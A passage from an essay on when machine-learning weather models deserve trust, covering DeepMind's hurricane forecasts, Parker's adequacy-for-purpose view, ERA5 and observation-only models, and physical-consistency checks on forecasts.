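Several people from NHC co-wrote the paper with DeepMind, including Cangialosi, the lead author of the verification report. So did the report's second author, Martinez, who works at Colorado State University. The report uses NHC's standard methods, and its intensity results are not especially favorable to DeepMind, so the overlap is no reason to dismiss it. But a check by people with no connection to the model would be useful, and independent benchmarks of cyclone forecasts exist.

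The model's success at forecasting intensity is the most surprising result. The fastest winds in a hurricane blow in a small ring around the eye, so modellers had long thought that accurate intensity forecasts needed a very fine grid. DeepMind's model uses data spaced 28 km apart, much coarser than specialised hurricane models use, and the company reports good results from a smaller version at 111 km. Training on records of past cyclones may be part of the explanation, but DeepMind calls it an open question why the model does so well at this resolution. Someone who trusts only understood mechanisms would treat that as a warning, but a computational reliabilist would see a research question that need not be settled before using the forecasts.

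### What the forecasters are unsure about

Hogsett, of the NHC, says that evaluating a new model takes a long time and that the Center does not like to judge one by a single success or failure. He calls Melissa "just one example" and says traditional models did better in other cases. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compared models over the whole 2025 Atlantic season and found DeepMind's the best for both track and intensity, but Freedman reports that its results varied from storm to storm.

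Franklin also told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster". He thinks they are in some ways harder to use than physics-based models, because they are not tied to physics and could produce any answer they find in past data. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that meteorologists like to know why a forecast is right, but that he doesn't know why this model's forecasts are. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who considers it the best model he has ever seen, says nobody knows why it fails either.

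Forecasters often have to decide whether to follow a model or depart from it, and this is harder when they don't know the reason for its prediction. If a physics-based model turns a storm north because a nearby area of high pressure weakens, forecasters can check from satellites and aircraft whether the high is weakening. Cangialosi's slides describe learned models as good for track and intensity but "not good for analyzing environment", meaning the conditions around the storm. For those, he recommends global physics-based models and some statistical ones. The spread of an ensemble helps a little in deciding whether to follow a model.

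Brown told AFP that individual models can also "wildly flip their tracks or intensity projections from cycle to cycle", which makes it hard for the public to plan. Physics-based models have this problem too. Cangialosi and colleagues measured how much four- and five-day track forecasts changed between runs in 2023–2025, and found that the official forecasts were steadier than three physics-based models and HCCA. They did not include DeepMind's model, so there is no figure comparing its steadiness with that of the others.

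A forecast record also belongs to a particular version of a model. Lowry says that developers can update AI models in weeks or months, whereas physics-based models get a new version once a year at best. DeepMind has already released two versions, the one that ran during the hurricane season and a later update. Frequent updates are one reason learned models have improved so quickly, but each update replaces the version that built up the record with a similar one that has no record yet. Testing the new version on past storms helps, but it has the same weaknesses as other tests on past data.

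### How far a record extends

The main objection to the second view is that a record is evidence only about conditions like those in which the model was tested. Buijsman and Durán give the example of AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind network, which predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately. They quote Skolnick and colleagues, who explain that it succeeded because scientists already had examples of essentially every shape that a single section of protein takes. New proteins therefore rarely fell outside the training data.

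Other biologists, Perrakis and Sixma, point out that AlphaFold 2 had not learned how the shape of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, depends on an iron-containing molecule called haem. AlphaFold 2 correctly predicts the shape of a haemoglobin chain as found in blood, but it predicts the same shape for the chain without haem, where that shape would not exist. A biologist who relied on its record alone would have had no reason to doubt the second prediction.

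Computational reliabilism needs a way to separate the two cases, and Buijsman and Durán concede that it lacks one. Someone has to state the range in which a model is reliable, which is difficult for a learned model. Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine found out how much warming their cloud network could handle only by running it past that limit. Forecasters also cannot assume that unusual storms fall outside the range. Melissa was one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, and DeepMind's model was useful throughout. A storm can be extreme in ways that have little effect on a network's accuracy, and a storm that looks ordinary can have some feature that makes the forecast worse.

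Hurricanes are also becoming stronger, wetter and slower-moving as the climate warms, according to the AFP report, so past seasons may gradually become a worse guide to future ones. Supporters of the second view can't fall back on physical equations, as supporters of physics-based models can, so they have to rely on new checks. These are unusually easy to make for weather, because every storm tests the forecasts within days and every season adds to the record. If a model's accuracy declined slowly, NHC could notice and reduce its influence in the consensus forecasts. But if a model failed suddenly in a storm unlike any before it, forecasters might find out only when the storm came ashore somewhere other than predicted.

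## The case for testing each model against a stated purpose

Wendy Parker thinks scientists should first state what they want to use a model for, then look for evidence that it will do that job. On her view, a model can deserve trust for one use and not for another, whether its developers derived it from physical laws or fitted it to data. Computational reliabilists, by contrast, trust a model with a good record, but they have no way to say how widely that record justifies trust.

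Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, builds on a 1994 paper in which Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, and that a good match with observations confirms it only in part. Parker thinks even partial confirmation is the wrong aim. Modellers simplify on purpose, so they usually know their model is false as a full description. Someone who believes a good match has confirmed "the model" may also trust its other results, even though the match is no evidence for them. AIFS, for example, predicted storm paths well but storm strength badly.

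### What counts as adequate

Parker defines adequacy in two ways. In the first sense, a model is adequate in a particular instance if using it then achieves the purpose. A scientist might use a climate model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and reach the right answer. The model was adequate that time, perhaps by luck, even if the same method would often mislead her about other changes in the climate.

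Her stronger definition concerns a type of use, specified by the kind of user, the method and the range of circumstances. A model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. How likely this has to be depends partly on what is at stake. In one of her examples, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether a storm surge, the local rise in sea level that a hurricane causes, will exceed dangerous levels at certain places within 48 hours. They follow a set procedure in normal circumstances, which include working computers and a climate like today's. If the surge model is adequate for this use, their predictions will nearly always be correct. The model might still be inadequate in a warmer climate.

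### Users, methods and circumstances

A model can represent its target well and still be inadequate for its purpose. Its equations might be so complex that users learn nothing from them, or one of its simplifications might amplify common errors in the starting data. In the second case, a better estimate of the starting state could make the model adequate without any change to the model. This matters for learned weather models because researchers often test them with starting data from the ERA5 reanalysis, while forecasters have to use whatever analysis is ready in time.

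Parker also describes Haasnoot and colleagues' study of flood protection and water supply in the Rhine delta. The researchers had five years to compare many possible policies, each running to the end of the century, so they needed a model that was both fast and accurate enough. A more detailed model could have been too slow to be useful.

Users also differ in what they will accept. Martin and Lin interviewed the head meteorologist of a reinsurance company (a firm that insures other insurers), who also does AI research. He said he and the company's head of data science argue "all the time" about trust and reliability. Statisticians in insurance traditionally look for simple models they can explain. If a company's statisticians refuse to set prices with an opaque model, the model is inadequate for that company, however accurate it is.

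Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, apply Parker's idea to emulators, learned models that imitate climate models with much less computing. They want developers to define the problem with future users before choosing data and scores. An emulator that gives one value a day may be inadequate for estimating wind power, even if it does well on a benchmark. They also found that only two of the 60 papers that had cited ACE2, a learned emulator of the atmosphere, by June 2026 used it for a concrete application. ACE2 is recent, and the count does not show why so few papers used it this way, but the result suggests that scientists can be impressed by a model's scores without finding a use for it.

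### Testing adequacy instead of accuracy

The most direct way to test a model is to try it on a sample of its intended uses. Someone who needs wind-power forecasts of a certain accuracy can check how often the model reaches that accuracy. The National Hurricane Center's checks of the 2025 season are a small test of this kind.

Some purposes rule out direct testing. Scientists can't wait for a nuclear reactor to leak to find out whether a model correctly predicts how the radioactive material would spread. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but Parker warns that success there may mean little if those places are flat and the reactor is among hills. How people built a model is also evidence of whether it suits a purpose. A climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab cannot show how ocean currents will change, however well it scores on tests. A learned model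 offers much less evidence of this kind because people can't read its weights.

Testing whether a model is adequate for its purpose is in some ways harder than testing whether it is accurate. An accurate model should match good observations wherever anyone tests it, so scientists can check one quantity at a time. An adequate model might contain large errors that cancel out, so an error in one part does not necessarily count against it, but a small change of method might stop the errors from cancelling. Scientists need some idea of how the model succeeds before they can interpret such an error.

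Parker answers four objections to this standard. One comes from the philosopher Joel Katzav, who argued in 2014 that it is too demanding for climate models, because scientists cannot tell whether these models predict long-term change within stated margins. He would ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities. Parker replies that showing real possibilities is also a purpose, and an easier one to achieve. Another objection is that some scientists just want an accurate representation. Parker replies that this can be a purpose too.

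Critics might also complain that Parker's standard unfairly counts users' mistakes against a good model. She answers that calling the model inadequate in those circumstances is only a description, and that the best remedy may be to improve the method. The last objection is that accuracy is what matters, and that faster computers will eventually make the most accurate models the best for everything. Parker agrees that many purposes need accuracy, but she replies that people will still have limited time and understanding, and that scientists have to choose among the models they have now.

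These are good replies, though the first concedes that scientists may sometimes be unable to tell whether a model is adequate for anything they care about. A newer criticism concerns data. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended the idea from models to data. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that adequacy for purpose can fail as a test when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Wallis's example comes from research on microbes, but developers of learned weather models are in a similar position because they cannot foresee every use of a published model. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that developers test a model for the purposes they state and that users test it again for their own.

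### Three kinds of realism

Parker's account does not specify which qualities of a weather forecast matter for which purpose. Ben-Bouallègue helps fill this gap by distinguishing three kinds of realism. Functional realism is how closely forecasts match what happened on each occasion, which RMSE and CRPS measure. Structural realism is statistical similarity to observations. Over many forecasts, the model's weather should have the same average, variability and amount of fine detail as real weather. Physical realism is consistency with scientific knowledge of how nature works.

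Improving one kind can damage another. Suppose that a set of single forecasts has the same average as the outcomes, that the outcomes vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between the two is 0.5. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of s, their mean squared error is

s² + 1 − 2 × 0.5 × s = s² − s + 1

The squared error is lowest, at 0.75, when the forecasts vary half as much as the weather (s = 0.5). Forecasts that vary as much as the weather (s = 1) have an error of 1, the same as forecasting the average every day. A developer who trains a network to minimise squared error therefore gives up some structural realism to gain functional realism.

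### Perfect forecasts

Ben-Bouallègue uses a thought experiment to put the three in order. Forecasts that matched the observations exactly on every occasion would also have the right statistics, and they would be physically possible because the real weather was. Forecasts with perfect structural realism only, drawn from exactly the same distribution as the weather, could be wrong on any given day, but they would still be physically realistic because each would describe weather that could have happened. Perfect physical realism alone guarantees neither of the others, since a model could obey every law of physics and still predict too many storms or put them in the wrong places.

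The order holds only for perfect forecasts. Real forecasts can improve in RMSE while becoming less like any possible weather, as the sum above suggests. Structural realism guarantees physical realism only if all the variables together have the right distribution, which is much harder to check than each variable separately. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* that developers who train models with CRPS often apply it to each variable or place separately, which does not ensure realistic combinations. For example, a model could predict the right number of hot days and the right number of snowy days but still predict snow on a hot day.

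### Trying to falsify a forecast

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists test a theory by looking for observations that contradict it. Ben-Bouallègue reverses this for learned models, taking well-established theory as given and rejecting a forecast if it describes something the theory rules out. Scientists can check whether winds and pressure are in the right relation, or disturb the starting state slightly and see whether the disturbance spreads as it should. They can also run a model far beyond its normal range and see whether it becomes unstable.

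Such tests can catch errors that ordinary scores miss. Generative models sometimes produce "hallucinations", features that look statistically plausible but that an expert would recognise as mistakes. For this reason, Ben-Bouallègue also recommends that experts examine individual forecasts, as forecasters have long done. A forecast that passes this examination could still be wrong, because many kinds of weather are physically possible.

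Scientists do not yet agree on whether or how physical realism can be measured, so nobody can say how much of it a given use requires. Ben-Bouallègue thinks people sometimes want it more than they need it, since physics-based forecasts contain artefacts too, but he still considers realism essential to building trust in learned models. The European storm Ciarán shows why it helps to ask about all three kinds. Learned models predicted the storm's path well, but they generally underestimated its strongest winds and sometimes poorly represented the processes that strengthened it.

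### One model, three uses

Suppose a coastal city has one learned weather model, trained on ERA5, and wants to use it for three purposes.

Energy planners want next week's temperature to prepare for heating demand. They mainly need functional realism, and they can test the model directly on hundreds of past forecasts. A forecast that smooths out small-scale detail might suit them well. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models over land in 2022. HRES was slightly more accurate for temperature one day ahead, but the learned model Aurora was the most accurate at longer lead times. If the planners also want to know the chance of unusual cold, they need structural realism, specifically an ensemble whose spread is reliable.

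The city's engineers want to know the worst storm that a new sea wall must withstand. They need to know how often storms of each strength occur, but not the dates of particular storms, so they need structural realism for very rare events. They also need physical realism, because wind and low pressure raise the sea together and must be consistent with each other, and because 40 years of data may contain no storm as severe as the one the wall must withstand.

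Biegert and colleagues counted how often each model forecast a record wind and divided this by the number of records that occurred. The ratio was 0.99 for HRES and between 0.15 and 0.27 for the learned models. The learned models missed 90–96% of the wind records, while HRES missed 62%. The learned models were trained to predict an average outcome and made single forecasts up to ten days ahead, so these results may not apply to models like GenCast or to long simulations. But an engineer who estimated the frequency of storms from forecasts like these would probably build the wall too low.

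The city's climate advisers ask what would happen if the sea were 2 degrees warmer. Nobody has observed that outcome, so they cannot measure functional realism, and they have no statistics from the warmer world to compare with the model's. They need physical realism and some reason to think the model responds correctly to the change. They also need to be able to change the sea temperature in the model while leaving everything else alone.

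Beucler and colleagues stress that such a projection differs from a longer weather forecast. The historical record contains only one course of warming, in which greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences changed together, so a network can learn their combined effect and fail when only one of them changes. In a recent comparison, several learned models reproduced the main features of the past atmosphere but responded differently when researchers raised the sea temperature by the same amount everywhere. The advisers cannot check a physics-based model against the warmer world either, and those models also disagree about future warming. But the advisers can inspect and change how such a model represents the processes involved.

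### Purposes drawn too narrowly

A critic could object that Parker makes trust too easy to earn, because anyone can narrow a purpose until a given model passes. A clock stopped at ten past four is adequate for telling the time at ten past four. Similarly, a developer whose hurricane model fails on most storms could present it as adequate for storms that turn north-east, if those are the ones it predicts well.

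Supporters of either physical or learned models could also choose the score that favours their side and call that the purpose. Biegert and colleagues scored the same forecasts of record heat, cold and wind in several ways. When they averaged the squared error only over cases in which a record occurred, HRES was generally best. The learned models were clearly better at longer lead times on a score that also counts false alarms. That score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far on either side of the old record.

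Parker's definition gives part of the answer. A model is adequate for a type of use only if it is likely to succeed across a range of cases, and she thinks such success is unlikely to be luck unless the type is defined so narrowly that it covers only a few. The better reply adds that users must be able to tell, before they use the model, that their case belongs to the type. Someone looking at a stopped clock does not know whether it is ten past four, and a forecaster does not know in advance which storms will turn north-east, so nobody could choose to use the clock or the model only in those cases. The same condition rules out scoring a model only on the records that occurred, since forecasters have to issue warnings before they know whether a record will occur. Users should choose among the remaining scores before they see the results, based on how much misses and false alarms harm the people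 who receive the warnings.

This reply works well for next week's temperature, where there are many cases. It is less helpful for the sea wall, where cases are rare, and for the warmer sea, where there are none. For those two, people have to argue from indirect tests, and they disagree about which tests matter.

### Four disputed questions

The three views of what earns a simulator trust lead people to expect different things, or to care about different things, on four questions that researchers can test:

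1. Do accurate forecasts also obey physical laws? People who trust models because of their physical origin count a violation against the model even when its scores are good. Those who rely on the forecast record care only if the violation makes forecasts worse. For Parker it depends on the use, so an error that hardly affects a temperature forecast could ruin an air-quality forecast.
2. Do learned models respond correctly to small changes in the weather? An ordinary record cannot settle this, because each day happens only once and nobody sees how it would have gone from a slightly different start. The answer matters for any use that involves asking "what if".
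3. Can learned models forecast extremes beyond anything in their training data? Melissa encouraged those who trust the record, but defenders of physical models doubt that a fitted function will extrapolate reliably. Engineers who design sea walls need an answer even if most forecasters rarely do.
4. Do learned models still work when conditions change, as in a warmer climate? Defenders of physical models have the most to gain here, because the forecast record comes from the present climate. Someone who needs only next week's forecast can keep checking the model as the climate changes, while someone planning for 2100 has to decide before the evidence arrives.

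## How much physics learned models take from their training data

GraphCast and similar learned weather models lack the equations of motion, but most of them train on ERA5, which ECMWF produced with a physics-based model. They also start each forecast from a state estimated with such a model. Their data therefore connects them to physics, although critics often say they contain none, and James Franklin described them as not tied to it. If a network has absorbed physics from this data, it has a better chance of behaving correctly in untested conditions.

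### How ECMWF made ERA5

ERA5 gives a value for every variable at points about 31 km apart all over the globe, although nobody has ever measured the whole atmosphere at once. Most weather stations are on land, and satellites measure radiation that depends on the temperature and humidity of deep layers of air.

ECMWF fills the gaps with four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), the method it also uses for its daily forecasts. The method takes a window of observations, 12 hours long in ERA5, and searches for the starting state from which the physics-based model would best reproduce them without straying too far from the previous forecast. For a single number, such as the temperature at one place, it minimises

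J(x) = (x − b)² / B + Σ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x)))² / Rᵢ

Here x is a candidate starting state, b is the value from the previous forecast, and yᵢ is an observation. Mᵢ is the physics-based model, run from x to the time of that observation. Hᵢ converts the model's state into what the instrument would have recorded, such as the radiation reaching a satellite. B and Rᵢ are the typical squared errors of the previous forecast and the instrument.

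Suppose the previous forecast gives 10 degrees with B = 4, and a thermometer reads 12 degrees at the start of the window with R = 1. J is lowest at 11.6 degrees, closer to the thermometer reading because it is more reliable than the forecast. If there is no thermometer, the sum is empty and the best estimate is the model's own forecast of 10 degrees.

In the full calculation, B also records how errors in different variables are correlated, so a pressure reading can correct the estimate of the wind nearby. An observation at the end of the window can correct the estimate for the beginning, because the model links the two times. *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the two roles of the physical model in data assimilation: keeping variables consistent with one another and carrying information through time.

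ERA5 is therefore a mixture of measurement and calculation. Its information ultimately comes from observations, but its assimilation uses less than 5% of those available, according to a set of ECMWF slides by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026), *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*. A network trained on ERA5 receives winds and pressures that already fit together roughly as physics requires, but it also receives ERA5's errors. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which describes a longer-range version of AIFS, had to replace ERA5's upper-atmosphere data for some years with a corrected version because of a known bias. ERA5's coarse grid also makes hurricanes too weak, and learned models can inherit this error.

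A network trained on ERA5 can forecast the weather more accurately than the physics-based model used to produce ERA5. Observations keep pulling ERA5 back towards the real weather, so the network learns from a sequence in which much of that model's forecast error has already been corrected.

### Where each forecast starts

*HealDA* (2026) notes that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 all start from a physics-based analysis. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) reports the same of ECMWF's learned ensemble.

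In their slides, Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that a better model could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, while better starting conditions could extend them by four or five. A learned model that beats HRES from the same starting state improves only the part of the forecast with less to gain.

*FuXiWeather2* (2026) calls models of this kind "essentially reanalysis emulators". Shipway, Bain and colleagues at the UK's Met Office more gently describe most learned models as an indirect blend of physics and data science in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026).

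### Three ways to contain physics

People who say that a learned model does or does not contain physics can mean quite different things.

There is physics in the data if the training examples obey physical laws, at least approximately. ERA5's examples do.

Developers put physics into the architecture when they build a law or a known property into the network. One of Beucler and colleagues' cloud networks had conservation laws built into its layers, and FourCastNet's developers changed its mathematics to suit a sphere. Hybrid models go further and keep the physical equations for large-scale motion. The Met Office's FastNet is a borderline case. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* explains that the developers changed the training score to encourage the right distribution of energy between large and small features, but a training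 score cannot guarantee that distribution.

A network has learned physics if its own calculations follow physical laws when it makes new forecasts. Forecasters need to know whether the calculations do, and physics in the training data does not establish that.

A network trained on physically perfect examples can still make physically wrong forecasts. Suppose the wind at some place will blow at 10 metres per second, from the east or the west with equal probability. Each kilogram of air has 50 joules of kinetic energy in both cases. A network trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, which is no wind and no kinetic energy. Networks that produce a range of outcomes can avoid this error. However, many different rules can fit the same examples, and some will fail in conditions outside the training data, as Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine's cloud network did over a much warmer sea.

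Someone who trusts models because they are built from physical laws has a reason to trust ERA5, but that reason does not automatically apply to a network trained on it.

### Forecasting from observations

Researchers can also test how well a network does without a physics-based model. Aardvark Weather, which Allen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a partial test. It forecasts from raw observations without a physics-based analysis, and its developers reported that it beat an operational physics-based model for several variables. But Lean and colleagues class it among the systems that learn from a combination of observations and analyses, so it could still have learned physics from the analyses in its training data.

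ECMWF's GraphDOP is a stricter test because Alexe, Boucher and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict later observations from earlier ones, without reanalysis or gridded climatology. The current version takes in 12 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments. It combines them into an internal state on a grid with points about one degree apart, advances that state in three-hour steps, and predicts what the instruments will record over the next 12 hours. It can also predict values at any place, including one with no instrument.

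In one test of what this network had learned, Lean and colleagues trained a version whose only input was infrared images from satellites that view one side of the Earth. Although these images do not directly measure surface air pressure, the network accurately placed a storm south of Iceland, with about the right depth, and located the jet stream. On the far side of the Earth, where it had no input, its forecasts drifted towards average weather and missed deep storms in the North Pacific.

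With the full set of observations, GraphDOP also forecast a storm that formed off Newfoundland in January 2023 and deepened by about 50 hectopascals in two days. This is good evidence that the network learned how storms are structured and grow, but weaker evidence that it learned the laws behind them, since it might have learned what such storms usually look like. For example, Lean and colleagues do not know how it inferred the upper winds. It might have tracked clouds between images, or matched the pattern in a single image to winds that usually go with it.

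Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, took a more direct approach by calculating which inputs most affected a given forecast. They concluded that the network captures physically meaningful processes, such as the movement of storms. A network that relied on accidental patterns would be less likely to pass this kind of check, but GraphDOP's own developers ran all of these tests.

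### How well these systems forecast

*Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, June 2025) reports that GraphDOP's upper-air forecasts were one to two days behind those of ECMWF's physics-based model. The newsletter article *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap. In tests on June 2022, the two models had similar upper-air errors in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics-based model was better. Near the ground, GraphDOP's temperature error started at 1.8 degrees, against 2.4 for the physics-based model at the same resolution, and stayed lower until day four. Its near-ground wind forecasts were better for all ten days.

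These figures cover a single summer month, and the researchers found larger errors in winter. The comparison near the ground also favours GraphDOP, because its developers trained it to predict weather-station readings. Forecasters have long used statistical corrections to bring physics-based forecasts closer to such readings, but Boucher and colleagues don't mention using any.

ObsCast, from Microsoft, has the best short-range results of any system without physics-based data. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two networks. One learns from weather stations how to turn satellite, radar and station data into a complete map of near-ground conditions. The other trains on those maps and forecasts the next 18 hours directly from observations.

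Over the United States, ObsCast had lower errors than HRES and two American physics-based models for most variables at most lead times. One of the American models, HRRR, has a grid spacing of 3 km and was slightly better than ObsCast for temperature beyond 14 hours. ObsCast's advantage in forecasting rain lasted only four to eight hours. At longer lead times, ObsCast was much worse than HRRR along the Canadian border, apparently because it received too little data about weather arriving from outside its area.

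Zhao and colleagues say that the map-making network has learned the underlying physics. They base this on its accuracy at about 800 stations kept out of training, where its temperature error was 5.9% lower and its wind error 17.5% lower than those of an existing American analysis. But a network could achieve this by interpolating well between nearby stations, so the result does not show that it learned any physical law. ObsCast also forecasts only conditions near the ground, over land, for less than a day, and much of the weather it forecasts is already visible somewhere in its input.

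ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes the widest test so far, a reconstruction of the atmosphere from 1981 to 2022. It used AIFS-DOP, a version of AIFS trained on observations with no reanalysis as its target. The model estimated the state of the atmosphere every six hours from the preceding 30 hours of observations, on a grid of about 112 km, and finished all 42 years in one working day.

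The researchers checked the reconstruction against observations that were not used to train AIFS-DOP or to produce ERA5. Its errors for upper-level winds were close to ERA5's at a comparable resolution. Its winds and pressures also had many of the relationships that theory predicts, including how those relationships change with latitude because of the Earth's rotation. However, it made some very dry parts of the atmosphere too humid and had too little energy in small-scale motions. Reconstruction is easier than forecasting, since the network has recent observations for every moment it reconstructs.

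| System | Data it learned from | Starting point of a forecast | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, GenCast | ERA5 | physics-based analysis | global forecasts |
| Aardvark Weather | observations and reanalysis | observations | global and local forecasts |
| FuXiWeather2 | observations and reanalysis | observations | global forecasts |
| GraphDOP | observations | observations | global forecasts |
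| AIFS-DOP | observations | observations | global reconstruction, 1981–2022 |
| ObsCast | observations | observations | near-surface forecasts for the US and Europe, to 18 hours |

Some of the strongest new systems combine reanalysis with observations. FuXiWeather2 uses reanalysis to keep its output physically consistent and observations to correct the reanalysis. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), from Google, reports better scores than ECMWF's learned ensemble on the vast majority of measures, and credits part of its improvement to training directly on observations. These results suggest that reanalysis is still useful, but they do not show whether its value comes from its physics or its completeness.

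### Andrews on theory-free machine learning

The philosopher Mel Andrews argued in 2023 that no machine-learning model is free of theory, because the people who build a model bring theory into it when they decide what to measure, how to process the measurements and what the model should predict. This would include GraphDOP, even though it appears to contain no theory.

GraphDOP fits this account well. Its developers chose temperature, wind, humidity and pressure because meteorology had shown that these matter. They removed suspect readings, gave the network each satellite's viewing angle, and arranged its internal state on a globe. Some of its wind data come from tracking clouds and water vapour in satellite images. The agencies that produce such data usually estimate each wind's height with help from a forecast model, so physics-based modelling can influence even a network trained on "observations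 alone".

Andrews's argument is a good answer to the claim that machine learning learns from data without human assumptions. It gives much less reason to think that a forecast is physically sound. Deciding to measure humidity is a theoretical choice, but it does not make a network conserve water. A critic could agree with Andrews and still distrust GraphDOP for the same reasons that Kawamleh distrusts learned cloud formulas.

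### What would settle the matter

The clearest evidence would come from a network trained only on observations. It would have to match the best systems several days ahead, throughout the atmosphere and in every season, and pass the same physical tests as physics-based models. Its physics could not have come from ERA5, so the network must have learned it from the observations or its designers must have built it in. No current system has done this. GraphDOP falls behind in the upper air after about a day, ObsCast does not forecast the upper air, and the best published evidence for AIFS-DOP concerns reconstruction.

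Failure would be harder to interpret, because a network could fail from gaps in its data even if the method were sound. Lean and colleagues say that observations may not cover the atmosphere well enough for this approach to reach its potential.

Researchers could learn more by training the same network three times, on ERA5, on observations and on both, and giving all three versions the same physical tests. If only the versions trained with ERA5 passed, the reanalysis would be supplying something that the observations lacked. Researchers could also train a network on output from a physics-based model with one law altered, then check whether the network followed that law in new situations. If it did, it would have learned the law from the data and not just patterns in the training examples.

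## Whether accurate forecasts also obey physical laws

Researchers can check whether a forecast obeys physical laws without knowing what the network learned, because those laws link the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure that the forecast gives for the whole globe. For several years each team chose its own checks, which made models hard to compare. In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) put nine checks into one open-source package and ran them on ten-day forecasts starting on each day of 2020 from Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi, HRES and NeuralGCM, which combines a solver for physical equations with neural networks.

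In most checks, a model does well if its forecasts depart from each physical law about as much as ERA5 does. ERA5 departs from these laws because real air doesn't exactly follow the simple balances in textbooks, most of all in storms, and because data assimilation prevents the dataset from conserving mass and energy exactly.

### Air, water and energy

The total mass of dry air in the atmosphere stays constant over a ten-day forecast. Surface pressure comes from the weight of the air above, so the total is

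M = Σ A × (p/g − w)

The sum runs over all grid cells. A is the area of a cell, p its surface pressure, g the acceleration due to gravity, and w the mass of water vapour above each square metre. Kasteleyn and colleagues fitted a straight line to M over each forecast and took its slope, in per cent per day, as the drift. They calculated the drifts in water vapour and in total energy (heat, latent heat in water vapour, gravitational energy and the kinetic energy of the wind) in the same way, then subtracted ERA5's own trend from both, because these two totals can change in the real atmosphere.

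| Drift over ten days, % per day | HRES | NeuralGCM | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | +0.0003 | −0.0001 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 |
| Water vapour, relative to ERA5 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.27 | +0.18 |
| Total energy, relative to ERA5 | −0.010 | +0.003 | −0.018 | −0.002 |

GraphCast lost about 0.03% of its dry air in ten days, which would lower the average surface pressure by about 0.3 hectopascals. This would be hard to notice on a forecast map, because ordinary weather systems change the pressure at one place by tens of hectopascals. Water content drifted more, and by day ten Pangu-Weather's atmosphere was nearly 3% drier than ERA5 and GraphCast's was nearly 2% moister.

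HRES also drifted, losing about 1% of its water vapour, and its energy drift was several times GraphCast's. Kasteleyn and colleagues think this is normal because weather centres tune such models for accuracy over days, not for exact long-term budgets. Solving physical equations evidently does not guarantee that a model's totals balance.

Missing data limit these checks. The archive of NeuralGCM forecasts has no surface pressure, so the researchers used ERA5's. NeuralGCM's near-perfect dry-air result is therefore little evidence about the model itself. FuXi's archive has no humidity, so FuXi has no conservation results. For some models the archive also lacks rain and evaporation, so a model that produced too much of both would pass the water check as long as its total water stayed close to ERA5's.

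### Detail lost over ten days

The kinetic energy spectrum shows how much fine detail a forecast contains. Researchers split the wind field into waves of different lengths, much as a sound engineer splits a recording into pitches, and add up the energy in the waves of each length:

E(k) = ½ Σ (|u|² + |v|²)

Here k is roughly the number of waves that fit around the globe, and u and v are the strengths of the eastward and northward wind in each wave pattern with that k. The forecast's E(k) divided by ERA5's is the share of energy the forecast has kept at that k. Kasteleyn and colleagues define a model's effective resolution as the wavelength at which this share falls below one half and stays there for five values of k in a row, so a shorter wavelength means more detail.

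| Effective resolution, km | HRES | NeuralGCM | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 112 | 315 | 269 | 320 | 334 |
| 5 days | 112 | 315 | 486 | 870 | 726 |
| 10 days | 112 | 315 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 |

In this comparison, HRES and NeuralGCM kept detail down to the shortest wavelengths their grids allowed. GraphCast had more detail than FuXi at 12 hours, but by day ten it had lost half the energy in waves about 1,100 km long. FuXi lost energy at long wavelengths and had too much at the shortest ones, perhaps because of noise between neighbouring grid points.

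The ranking depends partly on the threshold. If a model has to keep 90% of the energy instead of half, NeuralGCM's effective resolution at day ten is about 2,500 km, which is worse than Pangu-Weather's 1,670 km. Kasteleyn and colleagues rejected the stricter threshold partly because it made NeuralGCM look worse than its reputation. That is a weak reason, since a test should be able to show that a model's reputation is wrong. HRES ranks best at every threshold they tried.

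### Why low errors produce smooth forecasts

Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike place A or place B, with winds of 30 metres per second where it strikes and 10 at the other place. A network that forecasts the storm at A is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 at both places, for a total squared error of 800, so its expected squared error is 400. A network that forecasts 20 metres per second at both places is always wrong by 10 at each, so its total squared error is 200.

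The second forecast scores twice as well, although it contains no storm and the wind will certainly not be 20 at either place. Meteorologists call this the double penalty because a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized both for the storm that did not come and for the one it missed.

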